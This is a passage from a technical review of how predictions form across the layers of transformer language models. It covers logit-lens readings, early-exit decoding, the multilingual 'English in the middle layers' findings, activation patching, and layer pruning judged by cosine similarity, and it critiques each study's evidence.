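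In their most direct test, they found pairs of positions in the same text where the model ended on the same token but settled at different depths, such as layers 25 and 40. They copied the output of layer 25 from the early-settling position into the other position as the input to layer 26. In a large share of 200 such pairs, the prediction now settled at layer 26. When they copied states from before the settling layer, the prediction almost never settled at the layer that received the copy. They interpret this as a switch that the settling layer turns on. Most of the pattern would also appear if the copy simply transferred the prediction. The copied state already decoded to the final token, and the next layers had kept that token on top in the original run, while a state from several layers earlier did not yet decode to it.

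The order matters in practice under either explanation. Lioubashevski and colleagues point out that studies of layer removal often score only the top token, while many systems sample from the top several. Layers that look redundant when only the top token is scored may be determining the lower-ranked tokens that sampling also depends on.

### Refinement depth and the position of the evidence

Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, measured how refinement depth changes with the position of the relevant information in a long input. The task and data came from a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues. A model has to find the answer to a question in the one relevant document among several, and the experimenter varies the number of documents and the position of the relevant one. Liu and colleagues had found a U-shaped curve,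 with models answering best when the relevant document came first or last and much worse when it was in the middle.

Kongmanee repeated this procedure and decoded the hidden states with the logit lens. For each position of the relevant document, he recorded the layer at which the correct answer first became the top token and the layer at which it settled, averaging the results over ten independent runs. Accuracy was again higher when the relevant document was at either end of the context than when it was in the middle. The gap between the two layers, or refinement depth, showed roughly the opposite pattern. The correct token typically emerged in the middle or later layers. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long context, the token emerged at a similar depth but took many more layers to settle.

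This result may arise because the other documents supply rival answers that keep displacing the correct one until the late layers. Kongmanee did not test this explanation, and refinement depth alone cannot distinguish it from others. A depth of six could mean that the correct token appeared briefly in an early layer and then disappeared for several layers, or that closely matched tokens alternated as the top prediction at every layer. Refinement depth is also defined only for questions that the model answers correctly. Since accuracy is lower for middle positions, the averages for different positions come from different sets of questions.

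It is also unclear how far the result generalizes, because Kongmanee doesn't name the model or give the number of documents used in the question-answering experiment. A separate demonstration on a single sentence used GPT-2, which accepts at most 1,024 tokens, enough for only a handful of short documents. If the question-answering experiment also used GPT-2, its "long context" was much shorter than a long context for current models.

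Kongmanee concludes from these readings that layers are not equally essential for determining the final output, but he did not remove any layers. The logit lens in effect cuts off all later layers, so the readings do support one claim about removal. If "Canberra" settles at layer 9, cutting layers 10 to 12 at that position leaves the top token unchanged.

That claim applies only to the top token at that position when every layer above the cut is removed. It does not predict what happens when one layer is removed and the rest keep running, as removing layer 2 from the "Paris" model showed. The readings also do not show that the layers between where a prediction first appears and where it settles are the important ones. Kongmanee notes that many layers may serve functions that logits do not capture.

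### Stopping once the prediction has settled

Early exit is the practical test of settling. The model decodes its hidden state after each layer, and if some measure of confidence is high enough, it outputs the top token and skips the remaining layers. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, introduced an influential version known as CALM. They used T5, a model with an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the output, and let only the decoder exit early. It produces each token as follows:

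1. Run one decoder layer and decode its hidden state into probabilities.
2. Take the difference between the two highest probabilities as the confidence.
3. If the confidence reaches a threshold, output the top token. Otherwise run the next layer and check again.
4. Copy the hidden state from the exit layer into all the skipped layers, because later tokens will need keys and values from those layers.
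5. Go on to the next token, if desired with a slightly lower threshold. A mistake early in the text affects more of what follows, so the first tokens get the strictest test.

On the Canberra trace, a threshold of 0.3 would stop the model at layer 10, where "Canberra" leads by 0.33. This gives the right answer and saves two layers. A threshold of 0.05 would stop it at layer 7, where "Sydney" leads by 0.06.

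To choose the threshold, the user first sets a tolerance δ for how much the early-exit text may differ from the full model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Schuster and colleagues then try thresholds from strict to lenient on n sample prompts. For each, they measure the average difference D and, if it is below δ, compute

p = exp(−2n(δ − D)²).

The value p is an upper limit on the chance of measuring a difference as small as D if the true average were above the tolerance δ. They keep lowering the threshold as long as p is at most 0.05, and use the last threshold that passed. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.25, a measured difference of 0.20 gives p = 0.007 and passes, while 0.22 gives p = 0.17 and fails. In practice they used a somewhat tighter formula of the same kind. The procedure guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that the average difference on new prompts of the same kind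 stays within the tolerance.

With a tolerance of 0.25, an 8-layer T5 used an average of 2.6 decoder layers per token to summarize news articles and ran 2.6 times as fast. For translation from English to French, it used 1.8 layers and ran 2.8 times as fast. Tightening the tolerance to 0.1 raised the average for summarization to 5.7 layers and reduced the speed-up to 1.4 times. With a rule based on how little the hidden state changed between layers, the model used 7.97 of its 8 layers for summaries, even at the looser tolerance.

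Schuster and colleagues also tested an oracle, a rule that is given the full model's answer and exits at the first layer whose prediction matches it. On summaries it used only 1.5 layers per token, and the score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 38.32 to 38.24. But they had trained every decoder layer of their T5 to predict the next token, which encourages early predictions in a way that ordinary training does not, so the result doesn't show that language models in general settle after a fifth of their layers.

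Later work moved to decoder-only models, the design of most current language models. In its review, *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) notes that LayerSkip (2024) still depends on special training, which randomly drops layers so that the model learns to work without them. Shen and Zou (2026) avoid retraining in *River-LLM*. They first estimated the potential gain on Llama 3.2 1B, using exit layers trained in advance. If each token could exit at its best layer without overhead, the model would run 3.3 times as fast on grade-school maths problems, with a 6 percent drop in accuracy. In practice, the missing keys and values remove much of this gain. Recomputing them takes time, copying states adds error, and hiding the affected tokens from later ones damages the output.

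River-LLM therefore keeps a second copy of the layers with weights compressed to 4 bits. When the hidden state changes little across a layer, the token passes through the compressed copies of the remaining layers instead of the full-precision ones, and these copies fill in the keys and values. Shen and Zou measured speed-ups of 1.53 to 2.16 times on mathematics and code, and describe the output quality as high.

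River-LLM's speedup is useful for engineering but is weak evidence about when predictions settle, because a token that exits early still passes through a version of every layer. The compressed layers process tokens 2.4 times as fast as the originals, so a model that used only compressed layers should gain about as much speed as River-LLM's best result, without skipping any layers.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested how many layers ordinary models could skip. They used an oracle that compares each layer's logits with the final logits by cosine similarity and exits once the similarity passes a threshold. For each model, they looked for the threshold that skipped the most layers while losing at most about 5 points of accuracy. They tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and GSM8K (grade-school maths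 problems).

| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped on MMLU | GSM8K accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.41 → 0.38 | 4.69% | 0.21 → 0.17 | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.18% | 0.37 → 0.33 | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.32% | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0% | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.10% | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.62% |
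| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.74 → 0.69 | 7.26% | 0.61 → 0.57 | 4.48% |

In four of the six models, even an oracle could skip less than 1 percent of the layers. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline in skippable layers since Llama 2 to better training, which leaves less redundancy between layers. Similarity to the final state rises early and smoothly in Llama 2, but in Llama 3 and the Qwen models it stays low through most of the layers and rises sharply near the end.

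These numbers are lower than the share of layers that come after settling, because the oracle requires the logits as a whole to resemble the final ones. The layer 9 logits in the "Canberra" example might fail that test even though "Canberra" stays the top token from then on. Like the logit lens, the oracle is also less reliable on middle layers that use a different format, which can make a model appear to settle late. This may have happened with Qwen2 7B, whose middle-layer logits had low or even negative similarity to the final ones. The table therefore shows that this kind of exit is no longer worthwhile in these models, but not when their top tokens settle. Each test also used only 100 prompts.

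A test based on ranks also found only small savings. In *LayerLens*, a master's project, Rathi (2026) tracked the rank of the correct next token in Qwen3-0.6B and counted it as settled once it had stayed the same for five layers. Stopping there gave the full model's prediction 95.7 percent of the time but saved only 5.1 percent of the computation. The agreement rate overstates how well early stopping works, because tokens whose rank never stabilized ran through all 28 layers and so agreed automatically. For conjunctions, the method saved 21 percent of the computation but agreed with the full model only 85 percent of the time. Even high agreement may not be enough in longer outputs, where one changed token can spoil a calculation. *One Size Does Not Fit All* refers to a demonstration that exit settings can score well on token-level measures yet destroy correctness on the task.

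### Whether the path predicts correctness

Two predicted tokens can have the same final probability even if one ranked first from the middle layers onward and the other only at the last layer. If tokens that rank first earlier are correct more often, then how the ranking changed across layers gives information about reliability that the final probability doesn't.

Rathi tested this on 32,453 tokens of news, scientific, fictional and social media text. He scored each token's path by how steadily the correct token rose in rank, how early it entered the top 100, and how many layers it stayed in the top ten. He measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. The path score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final probability. But when the final probability was between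 0.4 and 0.6, it did much better than the path score, at 0.837 to 0.601. Tokens that rose sharply only in the last quarter of the layers were wrong 86 percent of the time, even when synonyms counted as correct.

The comparison is seriously flawed as a test of confidence. The path score follows the correct next token, which nobody knows when the model is in use. The score also partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict, because it counts the layers the correct token spends in the top ten, and the model's prediction is correct exactly when that token ends in first place. Given that advantage, a lead of 0.037 is small. A fair test would follow the token the model ends on and check whether predictions that settle early are more often correct.

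Lioubashevski and colleagues made that kind of comparison for the second-ranked token, using only the model's own ranking. When GPT-2 XL's top token was wrong, the second-ranked token was correct 32 percent of the time if it had settled in second place at least seven layers before the end, and 17 percent of the time if it had reached second place only at the last layer. This difference is large, and a system could use it at run time. But they did not compare second-ranked tokens with equal final probabilities. Tokens that settle early may simply be more probable, in which case knowing when they settled would add nothing to what the final layer already provides.

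## What early predictions contain and how later layers revise them

Arrival and settling layers show when the top prediction changes, but not which tokens rank first before the final one does. Gupta and colleagues counted those tokens in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and in Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B (32 layers each). They cut off English Wikipedia passages at random points, gave each model the text before the cut, and used the tuned lens to read the top token after every layer. They found that common tokens rank first in early layers and that later layers replace most of them with tokens that fit the context, a pattern they call "guess-then-refine".

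### Common tokens lead in early layers

Gupta and colleagues divided each model's vocabulary into four groups by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up 23 to 25 percent of the text, the next 90 make up 16 to 20 percent, and the next 900 make up 16 to 21 percent. The tens of thousands of remaining tokens make up 35 to 40 percent.

In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens account for more than 75 percent of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third after the final layer. Tokens from the rarest group are the top prediction for about 10 percent of the texts in early layers and for several times as many in the final layer. The trend is similar in the other three models.

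Gupta and colleagues measure how often predictions change using the flip rate, the share of a layer's top predictions that differ from the model's final prediction. When the top prediction after Pythia's first layer is one of the ten most common tokens, the final prediction is different about 80 percent of the time. When it is outside the 100 most common tokens, the flip rate is close to 100 percent. The flip rate falls with depth in every token-frequency group.

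Gupta and colleagues argue that training leads models to predict common tokens in early layers because those are the best guesses when little is known about the text. An early hidden state contains little context because it has passed through few attention sublayers. It also lacks the factual knowledge that earlier research located in the middle feed-forward sublayers.

The last step of this argument is weak because ordinary training scores only the final prediction, so it doesn't directly train early layers to make good guesses. The common tokens may instead come partly from the tuned lens and its training. The untrained logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with tokens from the rarest group leading in early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failures in those layers. They add that the rarest group is by far the largest, so meaningless readings would mostly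 fall into it.

The flip rate offers some evidence that the early hidden states contain information about which common token comes next, perhaps from the current word alone, and that the early readings are more than an average supplied by the lens. About 20 percent of the early guesses in the most common group match the final prediction. A lens that always showed "the" would probably do worse, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5 percent of the text.

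The word "refine" also suggests that later layers use the early guess as a starting point. They could equally ignore it and add enough to the right token's logit to make it the highest. The flip rate can't distinguish these possibilities, but one could do so by erasing the guessed token's direction from the early hidden state and checking whether the final prediction gets worse.

### Word type, frequency and difficulty

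Gupta and colleagues grouped the models' final predictions by part of speech and found the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked each predicted token first. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" reached the top rank at layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it near layer 20. At layer 10, the top token matched the final one almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for these content words. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more layers for harder predictions.

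Much of this difference follows from the frequency result. If the lens shows "the" after layer 1 for a large share of all texts, "the" will arrive early whenever it is also the final prediction. The early reading may have been a default that turned out to be right. Gupta and colleagues also measured the last layer at which each token moved into first place, and function words again came earlier. This measure has the same problem, because a default that no other token displaces also settles early.

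A common token can become the top prediction earlier than a rare one even if every layer raises the correct token's logit by the same amount in both cases. Suppose each layer adds 1 to the correct token's logit and leaves all other logits unchanged. If "the" starts 0.5 below the leading token and "kestrel" starts 12.5 below it, "the" takes the lead at layer 1 and "kestrel" at layer 13. "Kestrel" takes twelve more layers because it started further behind, not because it is harder to predict in this context.

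Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task the same but drew the tokens from different frequency bands in the training data. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D, so the answer was always a copy of an earlier token.

They then searched each model for the connections between components that carry out the copying. They found different sets of connections for rare and common tokens, but each set also worked on the other kind of token. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models used a different computation for rare tokens. A shared computation is compatible with the "kestrel" example but does not show at which layer either kind of token becomes the top prediction.

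The difference between word types may also arise partly because some words need more context. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), a study of earlier neural language models, found that predictions of frequent words were no worse when the model was given only the last 50 tokens, while predictions of infrequent words benefited from more than 200. Content words also needed more context than function words. This fits Gupta and colleagues' explanation, but a word that needs more context doesn't necessarily need more layers, because a single attention sublayer can reach any earlier token.

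The best evidence that frequency isn't the whole explanation would come from comparing the same token in easier and harder positions. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, includes one such example. It plots how close each layer's prediction was to the final one while the 36-layer GPT-OSS 120B answered a science question. Words such as "and" and "is" converged in fairly shallow layers, as did "boxed", part of a standard answer format. Answer tokens and tokens that followed a plus or equals sign converged much deeper. The answer, "13", converged at a deeper layer the first time the model wrote it than the second. Its frequency in the training data was the same both times, so the difference must come from the context. But this is a single answer, and the second "13" could be a copy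 of the first.

Chen and colleagues then turned the pattern into a score. They decoded every layer with the model's own unembedding and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, from the final distribution. They call the first layer where the divergence falls to 0.5 or below the settling depth, and they counted a token as "deep-thinking" if that layer was in roughly the last 15 percent. In this report's terms, the settling depth is closer to an arrival layer, since the divergence may rise again afterwards.

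They computed the share of such tokens in 25 answers per question from GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking on four mathematics and science benchmarks. Answers with a larger share tended to be correct more often. The share's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69, compared with −0.59 for answer length and 0.61 for the best measure of confidence. The share's correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, but it was −0.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on one mathematics competition.

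Each correlation uses only five points, because Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups and averaged the accuracy within each. The consistency across combinations is more convincing than any single value. But the result does not show that extra depth made the answers correct. Function words converge early, so an answer with more explanation and fewer calculations would score lower whatever happened inside the model. Decoding without a trained map may also make some tokens appear to converge late, as it can in Qwen models.

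### Facts that take several tokens

To test factual recall, Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", whose correct continuation is "New York City". For each correct answer, they recorded the first layer at which each token became the model's top prediction. One-token answers ranked first by about layer 15 in Pythia 6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, while the first token of a longer answer did so only by about layer 25 in both. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token became the top prediction near layer 27, the second near layer 20 and the third near layer 12.

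The later tokens are understandably easier. Once a model has written "New York", it can predict "City" from those two words without relying much on the mention of the Statue of Liberty. The low figure for the third token therefore reflects completing a familiar name more than recalling a fact. The averages also come from partly different prompts. Pythia's results cover 409 prompts for the first of three tokens, 846 for the second and 924 for the third.

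It is less clear why the first token of a long answer takes more layers than a one-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. Frequency could also explain the difference, because tokenizers usually give common words their own token and split rare names into pieces, so longer answers tend to be less common names.

When the models answered wrongly, long answers also needed no more layers on average than one-token answers. Gupta and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to pick out wrong answers that still made a factual claim, such as "New York" for the capital of the United States, and to mark where each answer ended. They suggest that long wrong answers need no extra layers because recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. Within these answers, later tokens still mostly appeared at earlier layers than the first token.

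### Gathering the options, then choosing

Gupta and colleagues tested models on four tasks with a few permitted answers each, including MMLU, with the options A to D, and SST, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt began with four solved examples. In roughly the first half of the layers, the permitted answers rose from far down the ranking of possible next tokens to the top. After that, mostly their order relative to each other changed. In Pythia, A had a slight advantage on MMLU in the middle layers, and "positive" led on average on SST until the very end.

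The ranks are not enough to show that the second phase is reasoning between the options, which is how Gupta and colleagues describe it. They tracked the answer the model gave, whether it was right or wrong, so a model that tended to answer A regardless of the question could produce the same two phases. The first phase may also be easy because the solved examples have already shown the permitted answers four times.

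An activation patching experiment tested the two phases without a lens. It copied the hidden state at the last position from a run on a sentiment prompt into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question, and recorded whether the output was an MMLU answer letter, a sentiment label or something else. The experiment repeated this at different depths.

When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead, even though it was given an MMLU question. This is probably because the patch changes only one position. The other positions still hold the question and the solved examples, so after an early patch the attention sublayers above can still bring the MMLU task back to the last position. After a late patch, they bring back too little to replace the sentiment label.

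Gupta and colleagues also used the tuned lens to predict the depth of the switch, which they took to be the first layer where the permitted answers fill the top places. The prediction matched the patching result in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B it was too late, because "neutral" was among the top sentiment labels although it was not an option, and a lower-case letter sometimes displaced one of the MMLU options.

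The patching result shows that the type of answer becomes fixed at the last position partway through the model. It does not show that the model chooses the label later, because a late patch transfers the task and the chosen label together. Separating the two requires patching between questions that share the same options.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used a reading test that exists in many languages. They picked questions that a model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the last position's hidden state from the successful run into the failing one. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, copying the state at layer 16 gave 22 percent accuracy, and copying it at layer 17 gave 71 percent. States copied from a different question never gave more than about 26 percent, which is what guessing among four options would give. By layer 17, the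 hidden state at the last position therefore carried the answer to the particular question. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same contrast.

This places the choice around the middle of these models, earlier than a lens suggests when it shows no option clearly ahead until the end. Part of the gap may arise because the model makes the choice some layers before the lens can read it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found such a delay in Olmo 7B Instruct. On one task, patching identified layer 24 as decisive, but the answer did not become readable in the vocabulary until a few layers later.

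Models may also do some of the comparison before the last position. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a probe could already identify the winning option from the hidden state at the end of the option list. Changing that part of the state there had almost no effect on the answer, but changing it at the last position before the answer had a large effect. The paper proposes that models evaluate the options as they read them and later convert the result into an answer token. If so, a lens applied only at the last position picks up the conversion but misses the evaluation.

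### English in the middle layers

In multilingual models, the leading token in the middle layers can also differ systematically from the final one. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models non-English prompts that each had one correct next token. When they decoded the middle layers with the logit lens, the English version of the correct word had a higher probability than the version in the required language. The last layers then shifted the prediction to the required language.

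In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) extended this from single words to whole sentences. As Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote the French ones. No English equivalents appeared first for "le" and "du". Nouns and verbs often passed through English, while function words rarely did so in Llama and Aya 23 35B. When the models wrote Mandarin, an English equivalent appeared in the middle layers for 71 percent of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69 percent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 percent in Llama and 41 percent in Aya, which has the most multilingual training of the four.

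These readings could mean that the model chooses an English word and then translates it. They could also mean that the model represents a concept that belongs to no language, and the unembedding maps the concept to an English word because that word's row is the closest match. Wendler and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which the concepts are abstract but lie nearer to English than to other languages.

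Schut and colleagues favour the first explanation and support it with steering, which means adding a topic's vector to the hidden state to make the model write about that topic. Even when the output was not in English, vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. This is evidence against a space that treats all languages alike. It is weaker evidence for translation, since a model that has seen far more English may have less noisy topic vectors in English. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) copied hidden states between translation prompts with different words and languages, for example from German–Italian to French–Chinese. The results suggest that a concept and its output language are partly separate in the hidden state, which fits the second explanation better.

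The amount of English detected also depends on the lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and a classifier that assigns a hidden state to the language whose typical states it most resembles. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two methods. The tuned lens favoured the language of the task, but it may miss an English stage, just as it missed the intermediate step "Mars" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bayazit and colleagues had no known right answer to check against, so they could not say which method is most accurate. Models also differed under the same lens. In translation between languages other than English, English words were strong competitors in Llama 2 7B, weaker in Aya 23 8B and weakest in Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of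 the three.

Patching offers evidence that does not depend on a lens. In another patching test, Qian and Scherrer took passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last position's hidden state from the good run into the bad one. When the good run was a translation into English, Gemma's output switched to English once the patch reached layers 15 to 16. States copied from an unrelated passage did this just as well, so the patch at that depth transferred the language but not the content. At layer 17, the state from the matching passage began to work better than the unrelated one. Language also transferred before content in two other models.

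| Model | Layers | English takes effect | Content takes effect | Closely related target language takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first signal, which Qian and Scherrer call an English default, could equally be an instruction that the model was following, because the prompts that supplied it asked for English. The experiment still shows that a request for English takes effect at a shallower layer than a request for one of two closely related languages, such as Swedish rather than Norwegian. The figures for closely related languages are less certain, because in Gemma those patches changed the language in at most 12 percent of outputs. The language may also depend on positions that Qian and Scherrer did not patch.

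Training on another language can change which language appears in the middle layers. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports a mixture of English and Japanese in models built for Japanese, with more weight on whichever is closer to the output language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer to mathematics problems in newer reasoning models and found a similar progression across languages. In R1-Qwen-32B, hidden states for widely used languages were more similar to those for English than hidden states for less common languages were.

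*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) examined CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese, at the first token of its reasoning. The top tokens were mostly Japanese from early layers on, and the paper concludes that the change of language is more than superficial. The measured curves support this less clearly than the tokens do, because the balance between English and other languages was similar in CAT-Thinking and Swallow, a comparison model that reasons in English, until the last few layers. The measurement also could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese, which share many characters, and Swallow's middle layers contained a lot of Chinese.

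## Measuring a layer by how much it changes the hidden state

Lens readings show at which layers a prediction changes, but not which layers the model could do without. The direct test is to remove each layer in turn and measure how much worse the model performs, which takes a separate run for every layer. It takes much less compute to run the intact model once and compare the vector that enters each layer with the vector that leaves it. If the two are nearly the same, the layer seems to have done little, and many researchers have treated such layers as dispensable.

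### The cosine score

The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer's cosine score is

score = 1 − average of h(l) · h(l+1) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖),

where h(l) is the hidden state entering the layer, h(l+1) is the one leaving it, and the average covers all token positions in a sample of text, known as calibration data.

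In the three-token "Paris" model, the layers score 0.22, 0.20 and 0.003. Layer 3 scores lowest, although it adds a longer vector than layer 1 does, because the hidden state already points mostly towards "Paris" by then and adding more in that direction barely turns it. The score also ignores length, so a layer that doubled every number in the hidden state would score 0. Removing that layer would still change the result, because the outputs of later layers would be twice as large relative to the hidden state.

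The argument for using the score goes as follows:

1. Removing a layer that returns its input unchanged does no harm.
2. Removing a layer that returns its input almost unchanged therefore does little harm.
3. So the layers with the lowest scores are the ones the model needs least.

The first step is true by definition, since the rest of the model receives exactly the same vectors. The second step is weaker because it holds only if a small difference in the later layers' input produces a small difference in their output, which the first step doesn't guarantee.

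### ShortGPT and the ranking of single layers

Two papers from 2024 made this kind of measure standard. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) call the cosine score Block Influence. They computed it on unlabelled text from a collection of books, ranked the layers, and deleted the lowest-scoring ones without retraining. The table shows the results of deleting about a quarter of each model. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense. The last column gives the share of its average score on 13 benchmarks that each model kept.

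| Model | Share removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 86% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 92% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24.2% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 85% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 24.7% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 87% |

The paper's introduction gives a somewhat larger MMLU drop for Llama 2 13B, from 55.0 to 52.2, but the drop is small by either figure. On all four models, ShortGPT kept more of the average score than three other compression methods did.

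However, a model's MMLU score can hold up even when its text prediction gets much worse. In a version of Llama 2 7B with weights compressed to 4 bits, removing 9 of the 32 layers, chosen by cosine score, left the MMLU score at 43 but raised perplexity on ordinary text from 8 to 41, so the model clearly needed those layers to predict text.

Men and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers first, which preserved MMLU scores fairly well but hurt perplexity more. Ranking layers by the length of their output relative to the hidden state worked nearly as well as the cosine score.

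### Why deep layers score low

Low scores mostly occur in the middle and later layers. *ShortGPT* found this in Llama 2 and Baichuan2, and *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) lists reports of redundant middle-to-late layers for Qwen, Mistral, Phi-2 and DeepSeek models.

Men and colleagues attribute the pattern to the running sum in pre-norm models, which is not normalized. At the start of training, every layer's output has about the same length, while the length of the sum grows with the square root of the number of layers. If each output has length 1 and is at right angles to the sum so far, then after L layers, the cosine similarity between the sum before and after the next layer is √(L/(L+1)). The score, which is one minus this similarity, is 0.29 when L is 1 and 0.016 when L is 30.

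In this idealized model, the score falls by a factor of 18 even though both layers add vectors of equal length to the final state and the final normalization divides both vectors by the same number. A low score in a deep layer may therefore reflect the size of the running sum more than any weakness of the layer. The derivation covers only models with random weights, but Men and colleagues also saw similarity rise with depth in trained models. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a related proposal that, under pre-norm, the variance of the hidden state can grow exponentially with depth and push the derivative of a deep layer towards the identity.

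Some evidence of redundancy in deep layers doesn't depend on the cosine score. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examined attention heads that put most of their weight on the marker at the start of the text. These heads are concentrated in deeper layers, and removing them hardly changed accuracy. Some parts of deep layers may therefore do little, even if the score exaggerates how little the whole layer does.

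The last layer is an exception to the pattern. Removing it raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only its feed-forward sublayer raised perplexity to 12.35, while removing only its attention sublayer raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that this last feed-forward sublayer is in effect part of the unembedding.

### Removing a block and retraining

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed a contiguous block of layers instead of picking single ones. The scores of single layers don't determine the score of a block. Suppose one layer turns the hidden state (1, 0) into (1, 1) and the next turns it back into (1, 0). Each scores 0.29, but together they leave the hidden state unchanged, so removing both would be harmless. Conversely, if ten layers each turn the hidden state 5 degrees in the same direction,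 each scores only 0.004, but together they turn it 50 degrees.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the number n of layers to remove.
2. For each possible starting layer, take the hidden state entering the block of n layers and the one leaving it, and compute the angular distance arccos(cosine similarity)/π. This is 0 for the same direction and 0.5 for a right angle.
3. Remove the block with the smallest distance and connect the layers on either side.
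4. If desired, retrain the model briefly, which they call "healing". They used 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

They measured the distance only at the last token, because only that token's hidden state depends on the whole text. They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came after they had removed 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama 2 models, about 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models.

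When Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama 2 70B, accuracy on MMLU stayed flat at first, but accuracy on GSM8K math problems and on HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers. One possible reason for the drop on GSM8K is that the model must write many tokens before it answers, so small errors add up. To test this, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU questions too, and accuracy again stayed flat at first. They concluded that deep layers probably matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. The test is a little weak, because even the intact model scored only about 43 percent in this format, compared with 69 percent when it answered directly.

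It is less clear how much the angular distance helps in choosing which layers to remove. Gromov and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that removes the deepest layers except the last, without measuring anything. Without retraining, the simpler rule did far worse, so the distance does help identify layers a model can lose. After retraining, the two methods performed nearly equally. The fact that a retrained model can lose a large fraction of its layers is therefore poor evidence that the distance finds the right ones.

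Gromov and colleagues also acknowledged a weakness in the argument. Even a slight change to the hidden state passes on to every later layer, so they expected removing an early layer to do more damage than removing a late one.

### A small change that decides the answer

An example with a two-number hidden state shows how the second step of the argument can fail. Each number is the logit of a different token. An early layer changes (10, 0) to (10, 0.5), which gives the layer a cosine score of about 0.001. A later layer adds 40 times the second number to the second number, giving (10, 20.5), so the second token now has the higher logit.

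Without the early layer, the later one has nothing to multiply, so the final state is (10, 0) and the model predicts the first token. The later layer's score is 0.52, about 400 times the early layer's, but the prediction depends on both layers.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this kind of case in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer that labels every input correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a cosine score of exactly ε. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

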